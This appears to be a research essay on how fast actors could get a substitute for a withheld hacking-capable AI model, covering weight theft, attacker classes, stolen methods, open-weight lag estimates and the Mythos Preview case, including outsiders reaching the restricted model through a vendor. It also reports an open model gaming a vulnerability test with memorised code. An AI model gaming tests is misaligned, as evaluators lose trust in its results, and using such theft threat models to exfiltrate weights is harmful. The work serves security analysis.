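If each organisation had a 0.5% chance of having its keys exposed in a given month, an invented but modest figure, the chance of at least one exposure that month would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. Real organisations differ in how well they protect their keys, and one flaw in software they all use could expose many at once. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to connect to several AI models, and Google Threat Intelligence Group expected this to expose a considerable number of AI keys.

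## Theft of model weights

Stealing a withheld model's weights is the only route that gives an actor all of the model's abilities permanently, because the developer can't take back a copy. A stolen API key works only until somebody notices and cancels it. Weight theft is also the route with the least public evidence. The public record contains two leaks by people who had received the weights from the developer, and no confirmed theft of a leading closed model by a state.

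### What a thief gains and still needs

A stolen copy can do everything the original can, unlike most models distilled from it. The thief also avoids the developer's filters and monitoring, which run on the developer's servers, and can train the model to stop refusing requests. An intelligence service that already had access to a developer's network could copy a model before it was announced, which would make the substitution time zero.

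The thief can also train its own models on the stolen model's outputs. It needs no account that the developer could ban, and it sees the raw reasoning and the scores for every possible next token, which developers usually hide. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to create the model.

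According to Nevo and colleagues, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and computing power to run it. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together. They consider it harder to protect than the weights because it is much smaller and more employees have to know it, and a thief might also be able to infer it from the weights. They estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than $5 per million tokens.

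A thief would probably pay more than that, because an ordinary hosting company can't be used to run a stolen model, and private machines often stand idle. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, 25 H800 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could just hold them, and 32 would leave some memory for processing. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek used for R1, running one copy on 32 chips would cost about $46,000 a month. The thief would have to process more than 9 billion tokens a month to bring the cost down to $5 per million tokens.

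The thief also has to install serving software, which spreads the model across the machines, and adapt it if the model's architecture is unusual. Hacking also requires a good harness, which doesn't come with the weights. A few competent engineers could probably do all this. The costs are trivial for a state and within reach of a successful ransomware group, so the main obstacle for criminals is stealing the weights.

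### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In early 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. It gave them the weights themselves rather than access through an account. About a week later, anyone could download the weights from public sources. Anyone able to run LLaMA therefore had to wait only about a week to get it, including criminals who could never have broken into Meta.

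In January 2024 an early model from the French company Mistral leaked through a customer, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak. Press reports put its performance near GPT-4's. This case has no comparable starting date, because Mistral had shared the model privately without announcing it.

Nevo and colleagues consider one of these leaks a clear case of permanently losing control of a leading model, and the other an arguable case. They don't say which is which, but the arguable case is presumably Mistral's.

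Both leaks came from recipients, not from break-ins at the developer, so they are poor guides to how soon somebody might steal a model such as Mythos Preview. Its approved users send requests to the model and don't hold the weights. The leaks become relevant if a developer lets a government agency or a contractor run the weights on its own machines. If 50 recipients each independently had the invented 0.5% monthly chance of a leak from the previous section, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be 95%.

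### RAND's five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues (2024) defined five security levels, which match five classes of attacker with different resources. A developer at level 3, for example, can withstand attackers up to class 3. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario discussed below, summarises the classes as follows.

| Class | Typical attacker | Budget, up to | Duration | Team |
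|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist | $1,000 | Days | – |
| 2 | Professional hacker, on a low-priority target | $10,000 | Weeks | – |
| 3 | Leading criminal group or disgruntled insider | $1 million | Months | About 10 |
| 4 | State-sponsored group or intelligence agency, in a standard operation | $10 million | A year | About 100 |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 |

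To define the levels, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to obtain weights, from ordinary software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. The list includes distillation, although it produces an imitation rather than a copy. The experts judged how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed against an average technology company with standard protection. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for classes 4 and 5. At least some criminals could attempt up to 30 others, so states and gangs differ mainly in how likely they are to succeed and how long they can keep trying. The experts agreed much less about states' capabilities than about criminals'.

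The durations in the table look long compared with the four to seven months by which open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones on cyber tests. An agency that began a year-long theft operation on the day a model was announced might be able to download an equivalent model before it finished. Theft is faster than waiting mainly when the attacker is already inside the developer's network, or has already recruited an employee, when the model appears. Few criminal groups can keep such access ready for years, as a major power can.

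Dean defines the levels more exactly, saying that a developer reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping an attacker of that class from stealing the weights within two months. Even so, if ten such attackers tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%.

The two-month limit matters because the file is so large. The shortest possible time for a theft over the network is:

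time to copy the weights = size of the file / rate at which data can leave unnoticed

Copying 2 terabytes in two months requires an average rate of about 0.4 megabytes per second. If a developer could limit unexplained outgoing traffic to a tenth of that rate, the copying would take 20 months, and an open-weight equivalent would probably be released first. Dean considers restricting the fast internet connections out of data centres the main challenge in reaching level 3. But a smaller or compressed model would take less time to copy, and the limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying the data out of the building.

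### Where developers stand

Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 in December 2024, because about 1,000 employees at the leading companies could work with the weights, which made theft by insiders hard to stop. He thought Google might be at level 3. On this estimate, a leading criminal group would have had a realistic chance of stealing some of the world's best models. He expected the American companies to reach level 3 during 2026.

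There is little public information to check this against. Anthropic activated a stricter security standard, ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard is meant to protect against most criminal groups, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. That would place it below RAND's level 3 for insiders and well below level 4, though Anthropic doesn't use RAND's scale. *Security*, a talk published by Far.ai, says that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, but predicts that companies will increasingly confine weights to data centres.

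On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna sent letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking about their defences and every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters). The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Nobody seems to claim level 5. A first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026 and describes security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable states. Dean estimates that moving from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year, even as a top government priority. Most of the security professionals he polled expected the move to need government help. If those estimates are right, a developer that discovers a dangerous ability during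 testing can't reach level 5 before others catch up unless it started at least a year earlier.

### No confirmed theft by a state

By December 2026 no government or developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading closed model. Alper notes that few thefts of weights by malicious actors have come to light, while there are many reports of distillation. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November attributes much of China's apparent progress to "capabilities extracted from American models". None of its five main findings concerns stolen weights, but the report also has a classified annex.

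This silence is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Nevo and colleagues report that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts told them that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. A developer that discovered a theft would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government might not want to reveal how it found out. A state that stole a model would have even less reason to disclose the theft, and could use the model inside its own agencies, where no outsider would see it.

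The lack of public reports of theft is better evidence that criminals have not stolen a leading model than that states have not. A gang that stole one would probably use it against many victims, sell access or demand a ransom for not publishing it, and any of these would attract attention. A state could also have stolen an early or partial copy that turned out to be useless and so did not replace the withheld model.

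Unauthorised use of a model isn't evidence that its weights were stolen. Outsiders got access to Mythos Preview, but they used the model where it was running and did not copy the weights.

### Forecasts of a theft

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about how AI might surpass humans at all intellectual work, gives the most detailed forecast. In it, China steals the weights of the leading American company's best model in early 2027. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the American models are by then close to automating all programming, and with it much of AI research. China is well behind in the scenario and steals the weights to avoid losing the race.

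In Dean's account of the security side, the developer has only just reached security level 3 when the theft happens, so it can stop criminals but not a state. The American government learns of the theft within a month and helps the company reach level 4. Detection within a month is an optimistic assumption if most such intrusions go undiscovered for years. If detection were that fast, the current lack of reported thefts would be somewhat better evidence that none has happened, though the government might still keep one secret.

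The theft gains China less than one might expect. Dean estimates that China is about six months behind before the theft, and Lifland estimates that it is still a few months behind afterwards, because the leader keeps improving its models. But an agency that only wants to do what the stolen model can do can start as soon as its copy runs, even if the American company has a better model by summer.

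The early 2027 date has not arrived, so the forecast can't be checked yet. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but it did not grade the theft or the security levels. At that pace, the scenario's period of automated programming and research would begin in late 2027. The project's own model, which also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, puts the start in mid-2028. If China waits for the same trigger, the theft would be delayed by a similar amount.

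It may not wait, however, because Mythos Preview gave intelligence services a reason to steal a model for its hacking ability alone, long before it could automate AI research. Dean also expected China to start merging its AI companies into a single national project around mid-2026. This has not visibly happened, since Z.ai and Moonshot still release competing models under their own names. Stealing the leading American models is also less attractive as long as such companies publish the weights of models a few months behind them.

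The forum post *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that urged American laboratories to lock down their weights and methods. The post argues that if a near-equivalent can be downloaded months later, the lockdown "buys time, not denial". A commenter objected that open models are still far behind. Even a delay of a few months can provide the whole benefit of withholding a hacking model, if defenders use that time to repair their software.

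Dean also asked security professionals at workshops whether a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, and found a strong consensus that one would. People who attend workshops on AI security may be unusually worried about theft, and their prediction includes thefts that the public never hears about. Lifland said that he and his coauthors tried to get the overall course of AI 2027 right and filled in many details that were individually unlikely. The exact date it gives for a theft is best read as part of a plausible story, and I would not derive a monthly rate from it.

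### Stolen training methods

Stealing the methods behind a model is easier than stealing the model. Dean estimates that a thief would need only about a kilobyte a month to follow the most important new ideas, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights. By these figures the difference is a factor of two billion, though he says a million. An employee can memorise a kilobyte, so limits on outgoing traffic wouldn't prevent this kind of theft. Dean also assumes that about five of the 1,000 best-informed employees (0.5%) at the leading American company pass secrets to the other side. He bases that figure loosely on the spies in the Manhattan Project, and no public evidence shows that it applies to AI companies.

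Twenty experts at a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated exploiting human weaknesses as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Some leaks through people involve no theft, such as when an employee says too much at a conference. A rival can also hire people who know the methods.

For an actor who has the chips, data and engineers to train a model, stolen methods may be worth more than stolen weights, because the same idea can improve every later model. The catch-up calculation used for DeepSeek gives a rough idea of the time saved:

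years saved = ln(efficiency gain from the stolen methods) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

If the stolen methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of three, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the theft saves about seven months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power then waits 8 months instead of 15. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the theft saves a year. These savings are upper limits, because the follower needs time to make the methods work on its own machines and may have discovered some of them already. Some ideas also lose their value within weeks, when somebody else finds or publishes them.

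A ransomware group can't do much with instructions for training a large model from scratch, except sell them. Methods for improving a finished model would be more useful to it, since they can be cheap to apply to weights that are already public. A group that had stolen the instructions for a step like the one from DeepSeek's V3-Base to R1 would need fewer experts to repeat it.

In the best-documented theft of AI secrets, an insider took files for about a year. Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He faced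 up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

The documents concerned AI chip technology, which Ding wanted to use for a start-up in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The charges did not concern model weights, so the case doesn't show when anyone obtained a substitute for a withheld model. But Ding was still working at Google in December 2023, 19 months after he began copying the documents, and the verdict came 44 months after he began. At the same pace, a theft of weights that began in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would lead to a verdict around the end of 2029.

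## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

An actor that has to wait for a model it can download will wait roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones in capability. Estimates of that lag for 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to ten, mostly because testers compared different models on different tasks.

### Matching an open model to an older closed one

The simplest method starts from a new open model and looks back:

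lag = release date of the open model − release date of the first closed model with at least the same score

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this rule to a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scored as high as GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older.

In July 2026 UK AISI made the same kind of comparison for hacking alone. Its "narrow" tasks each test a single skill, such as analysing a compiled program or exploiting a website. Every model got five attempts at each of 70 tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The match at the hardest level is weak evidence because only 8 of the 70 tasks call for someone with more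 than ten years' experience. Developers mostly worry about such expert work when they withhold a model.

AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four subnets. The attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then got stuck.

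V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best hacking models even when it was new. V4-Pro was therefore at least seven months behind the closed frontier on this test. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag.

AISI has only a few simulated networks, so it gives them less weight than the narrow tasks. When a model gets stuck, AISI also can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long job. The networks have no defenders, and the attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. However, AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its software to get the best out of them.

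The open models were much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so users might pay more or less.

AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed since, but the evidence is limited because the older figure comes from internal evaluations, the newer one comes from two models, and the two ranges overlap.

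### CAISI's common scale

Matching works only if some closed model happens to have a similar score on the same test. CAISI's method can compare models that took partly different tests. It borrows a technique from school examinations called item response theory, which gives each student an ability score and each question a difficulty score. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. A computer then finds the scores that best explain which models solved which tasks. In CAISI's points, the formula is:

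chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((task difficulty − model ability) / 400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, where the odds are the number of successes for each failure. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points better solves it 91% of the time. A 10% chance rises to 53%, and a 1% chance to about 9%. (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the same 400 points as a tenfold jump in probability, which is impossible for any task that the weaker model solves more than a tenth of the time.)

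In May, CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, and therefore about eight months behind the frontier. It scored V4 Pro at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. Given the 460-point gap, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

The eight-month gap is an average across subjects, and V4 Pro trails by much more in some than in others. It scored 96% on a university's mathematics competition for high-school students, the same as GPT-5.5. On a set of hard hacking exercises, it scored about 32%, compared with GPT-5.5's 71%.

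The choice of tests matters just as much. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included some that no developer could have trained on. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, objects that a few unusual tests heavily influence CAISI's overall score, including one that only CAISI can run. It also criticises CAISI and Epoch AI for testing models in a simple loop of commands, when developers train them to work inside more elaborate tools such as Claude Code. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while Artificial Analysis's index shows it roughly constant.

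The choice of tests mattered less for GLM-5.2, at least in hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks and found the model level with Opus 4.6. AISI had also matched it to Opus 4.6, using its own tasks.

### Epoch AI's running average

Epoch AI compares the best open and closed models over time on its index of many benchmarks. In October 2025, it put open models' average lag at 3 months, or about 7 points on the index. By May 2026, it had measured an average lag of 4 months since January, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If closed models start improving faster, an open model that stays four months behind will fall further behind in ability.

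| Published | Measured by | Open model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average | General index | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average since January | General index | 4 |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General index | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several subjects | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
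| July 2026 | UK AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 |

The estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails closed models are the hardest to reconcile. CAISI estimates 8 months across five subjects, while AISI estimates 5 months for hacking alone. The difference in subjects can't fully explain the gap, since V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's hacking exercises. CAISI had to estimate that score from part of the exercises, and the two institutes used different tasks. V4 Pro's poor result in AISI's simulated networks suggests that its lag is closer to 8 months for long attacks and 5 months for short ones.

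Epoch AI's general figure is lower partly because it tracks whichever open model is best at the time, and V4 Pro may have been a weaker release. Epoch AI's cyber figure for GLM-5.3, which Barry published in October, is higher than what CAISI and AISI found for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. The tests differ, and the best closed models had made an unusually large jump in April, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the gap widened over the summer.

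### A lag measured backwards

All of these figures measure the age of the closed model that today's open model has caught up with. Someone deciding whether to withhold a new model needs to know how long others will take to catch up with it. *How far behind are open models?* illustrates the difference with o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. It isn't obvious whether the 4.3 months between them were the gap in September 2024 or in January 2025. The distinction hardly matters if progress is steady, but it matters a lot just after a jump.

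Mythos Preview was a jump in capability, and GLM-5.2's four-month lag did not predict how far it would trail Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57%, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

The same article describes a statistical bias, the winner's curse, that makes the lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a threshold often had some luck on that test. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass early by luck.

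Open models can seem to trail closed ones by less than they do if they saw the test material in training. The security firm Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. But an open model released six months after its closed rival can have trained on six more months of published code and exploits, so memorization may account for part of its apparent progress.

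### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the clearest example of a model close to the frontier in general capability but far behind it in hacking. Moonshot released it as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July, based on "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running code of its choice. The last milestone gives an attacker control of the target, so the number of flaws for which a model reaches it is more informative than the percentage score.

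| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, full control (of 41 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The Last Ones, average steps (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks (of 10 runs) | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

These results suggest that Kimi K3 was a real advance on GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, but still could not replace the leading models for building exploits. The two institutes concluded from its one complete attack on "The Last Ones" that it can attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once it has access to the network.

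On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 was probably about 25 points behind Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld in April, and 44 behind the best models of July. Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, so the leading models, which averaged 76%, were probably newer and better. Some of the difference may come from a change in CAISI's set-up, because GLM-5.2's score also rose, from 21% to 24%. The Anthropic figures that Kumari reports also suggest that the leading models were better, since Mythos Preview completed an exploit in only 14% of its attempts, while CAISI's leading models gained full control in almost half of the tasks.

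The institutes also tested the American models with the developers' filters switched off, to measure everything the models could do, but ordinary customers get versions that block much of this. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits, so for a criminal without special access, the practical gap between it and the American models was smaller than the table suggests.

### Could Kimi K3 have learned from Claude Fable 5?

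Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5's best outputs before the three agencies made the same accusation in September. Moonshot credits the model's performance to its own changes to the architecture.

The dates leave little room for such training but don't rule it out. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and yaroslavvb's data from 17 June include it, so Moonshot had between 29 and 45 days before it released Kimi K3. Over the summer, Anthropic counted about 250,000 exchanges a day between Moonshot and all Claude models. At that rate, Moonshot could collect 3.5 million exchanges in two weeks, more than four times the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. DeepSeek's main reinforcement learning runs took less than two weeks. A well-organised company could collect that many exchanges and complete similar runs in a month, but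 it would have almost no time left for testing.

Moonshot could not have trained a new large model from scratch in that time. If Moonshot did use Fable 5, it was to refine a nearly finished Kimi K3. Most of Kimi K3's abilities must have come from elsewhere, which could include older Claude models.

### Why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the uneven scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Kimi K3 would have learned a lot about programming and general knowledge from Claude's answers but very little about exploits. Z.ai's staff gave up on Fable 5 because the filters spoiled its answers, which makes this explanation plausible. Building exploits also takes many steps, and student models in the distillation experiments learned such tasks poorly by imitation.

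But Moonshot's models were good at mathematics and mediocre at hacking even before Fable 5. In December 2025, CAISI reported that the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on a Stanford mathematics competition, compared with GPT-5's 92%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40%, compared with GPT-5's 74%. This suggests that Moonshot had never made hacking a priority. Z.ai evidently did, and its GLM-5.3 built complete exploits only a month after Kimi K3 came out.

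Small test sets add uncertainty, but they can't explain the difference in exploit building. Kimi K3 failed to gain full control in any of the 41 tasks, which would happen only about one time in twenty if its true success rate were 7%. Its true rate on tasks of this type is therefore very probably below 7%, while the leading models managed 49%. However, all 41 flaws are in one browser engine, and Kimi K3 might do better on software that is easier to attack. CAISI also had to place Kimi K3 on its cyber scale using ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests CAISI could run.

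The count of complete attacks on "The Last Ones" is less reliable. With ten runs each, two equally good models would by chance produce a split as uneven as one success against six in about 6% of comparisons. The average number of steps completed is better evidence because it includes the progress made in every run.

Moonshot's priorities therefore seem the most likely main cause. Claude's filters may have contributed by keeping Kimi K3 from picking up hacking skills as a by-product. A substitute for a withheld hacking model depends on some open developer wanting to build one, and a strong general model may come out first that doesn't hack well enough to replace it.

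### The gap at the end of 2026

Open models looked almost level with closed ones in two tests in November. In one, the Israeli company A Security built web applications with planted flaws and had seven models try to exploit them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in each run, GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%, and the other closed models found fewer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models.

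Each test environment had 14 flaws, so 93% means 13 flaws and 86% means 12. DeepSeek's model and Gemini differed by one flaw per run. When several models find nearly every flaw, the test is too easy to measure how far apart they are. A Security's software also gave each model the same 100 leads, which removed much of the searching. The test included no Anthropic model. The costs leave out parts of a full scan, such as the initial search for leads.

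The other test, by the evaluation company Vals, included GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI restricts to approved users. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a Wired story, reports that it achieved about 81% of the objectives in two simulated company networks. A downloadable DeepSeek model achieved 73%. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

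The gap was larger in the harder of the two networks, where the attacker had to break into one company to reach another. The OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives there, and the DeepSeek model achieved 21. The DeepSeek model might be good enough for an attacker who can make several attempts. But breaking into a simulated network is a different task from finding and exploiting new flaws in a browser, so the DeepSeek model isn't necessarily a substitute for models that OpenAI or Anthropic withhold because of that skill.

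The best closed models had meanwhile improved. On 1 December UK AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with much better defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. It was one of the models that DeepSeek and Z.ai had beaten in A Security's test, so they had beaten a model well behind the frontier.

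Zero Energy still has limits because nobody monitored the network for intruders, AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours and cost $168.

If the recent lag holds, an open-weight model should break into Zero Energy four to eight months after GPT-6 Astra's release. But that lag was again measured in retrospect, and it may not hold here because these models succeeded at something their predecessor could not do at all.

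### What the lag leaves out

Release dates don't show when a developer finished a model. Suppose an American company uses a new model internally for three months before release, and a Chinese company waits one month. The lag between the dates they finished their models is then two months longer than the lag between their releases. Some comparisons also leave out withheld models. CAISI's eight-month lag for V4 Pro is measured against publicly released American models, so it excludes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that same April.

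A state agency could shorten its wait by training an open model further on its own collection of exploits, and the result would not appear on any benchmark. The version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot offered to the public scored zero out of 41, but an agency with good engineers might raise that score considerably through such training.

Criminals still have to fit a new model into their work after its release, but they start quickly. Nine days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get it to help them. Such discussion doesn't mean they can carry out a successful attack, but criminals can adapt faster than many of their victims. The head of the nonprofit SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital can't do.

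Hardware can add more delay. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's data-centre chips, so a group that wants to run everything on its own desktop computers has to wait for a smaller model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card were up to a year behind the frontier in August 2025.

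## Claude Mythos Preview, from restriction to substitute

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected defenders. A small group of outsiders was using it the same day. OpenAI released a rival, GPT-5.5, on 23 April. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which builds working browser exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. This case has the fullest public record of any withheld model, so it is the best one for comparing how long each of these routes took.

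### What Mythos Preview could do

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model combined four browser flaws into an attack that broke out of both the browser's and the operating system's protective barriers, work that would normally take experts months. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for exploits in the evening and had complete, working ones the next morning.

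*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into parts of an attack and join those parts into a complete one, rather than its ability to find flaws. No public benchmark was hard enough to measure this ability in April, but two suitable ones appeared within weeks.

One was ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. With six attempts at each flaw, Mythos Preview ran code of its choice through 21 of them. No other model did so in the same set-up, though one did for two flaws with special software around it. The other benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source projects. Within two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of them, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months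 older. Anthropic ran these trials of its own models, but the ExploitBench team checked the results on that benchmark. The ExploitGym figures come from runs with some of the software's defences switched off.

Mythos Preview's lead was much smaller in a test of stealing cryptocurrency. The models attacked 12 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money) that real thieves had robbed in 2026. In simulation, Mythos Preview stole $35 million and the next-best Claude model stole about $20 million. That second model was already on general sale, so a thief could have done more than half as well with it if its safeguards didn't stop them.

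### Unauthorised access on the first day

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview since the day of its announcement. The group gathers information about unreleased models in a private Discord channel. According to The Next Web, it had reached the model through a third-party vendor and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor had apparently helped.

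This group's substitution time was zero for every task because it was using the withheld model itself. It still had access when Bloomberg published its story, so its access lasted at least two weeks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access extended beyond that vendor or affected its core systems. The Discord group that reportedly gained access told Bloomberg it was only curious. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group used the model for "building simple websites".

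Much of this rests on the group's own account, and Anthropic's statement doesn't confirm what the group did with the model. Nobody has verified a member's claim to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos Preview, but not that the group avoided harmful uses.

David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, said that if a Discord group could get in, the model has "already been breached by China". He argues in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. His guess about China is plausible, because a major intelligence service is better at recruiting insiders than a group of hobbyists, but he offered no evidence that any service had done it. The known access came through one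 of Anthropic's own vendors, so a shorter list of approved companies might not have prevented it.

Criminals can't count on finding such a contact. The Russian-speaking group that later attacked about thirty AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model never reached it. At least one intelligence service, the US National Security Agency, needed no substitute because it was already using Mythos Preview with permission by 21 April, according to an Axios report that Tech Brew cites.

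### GPT-5.5 after 16 days

About a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was also restricted. GPT-5.5 followed on 23 April. At first, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked about equally good at cyber tasks. Epoch AI explains that many of the benchmarks used to compare them were close to saturated, meaning the models already scored near the maximum. ExploitBench and ExploitGym later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

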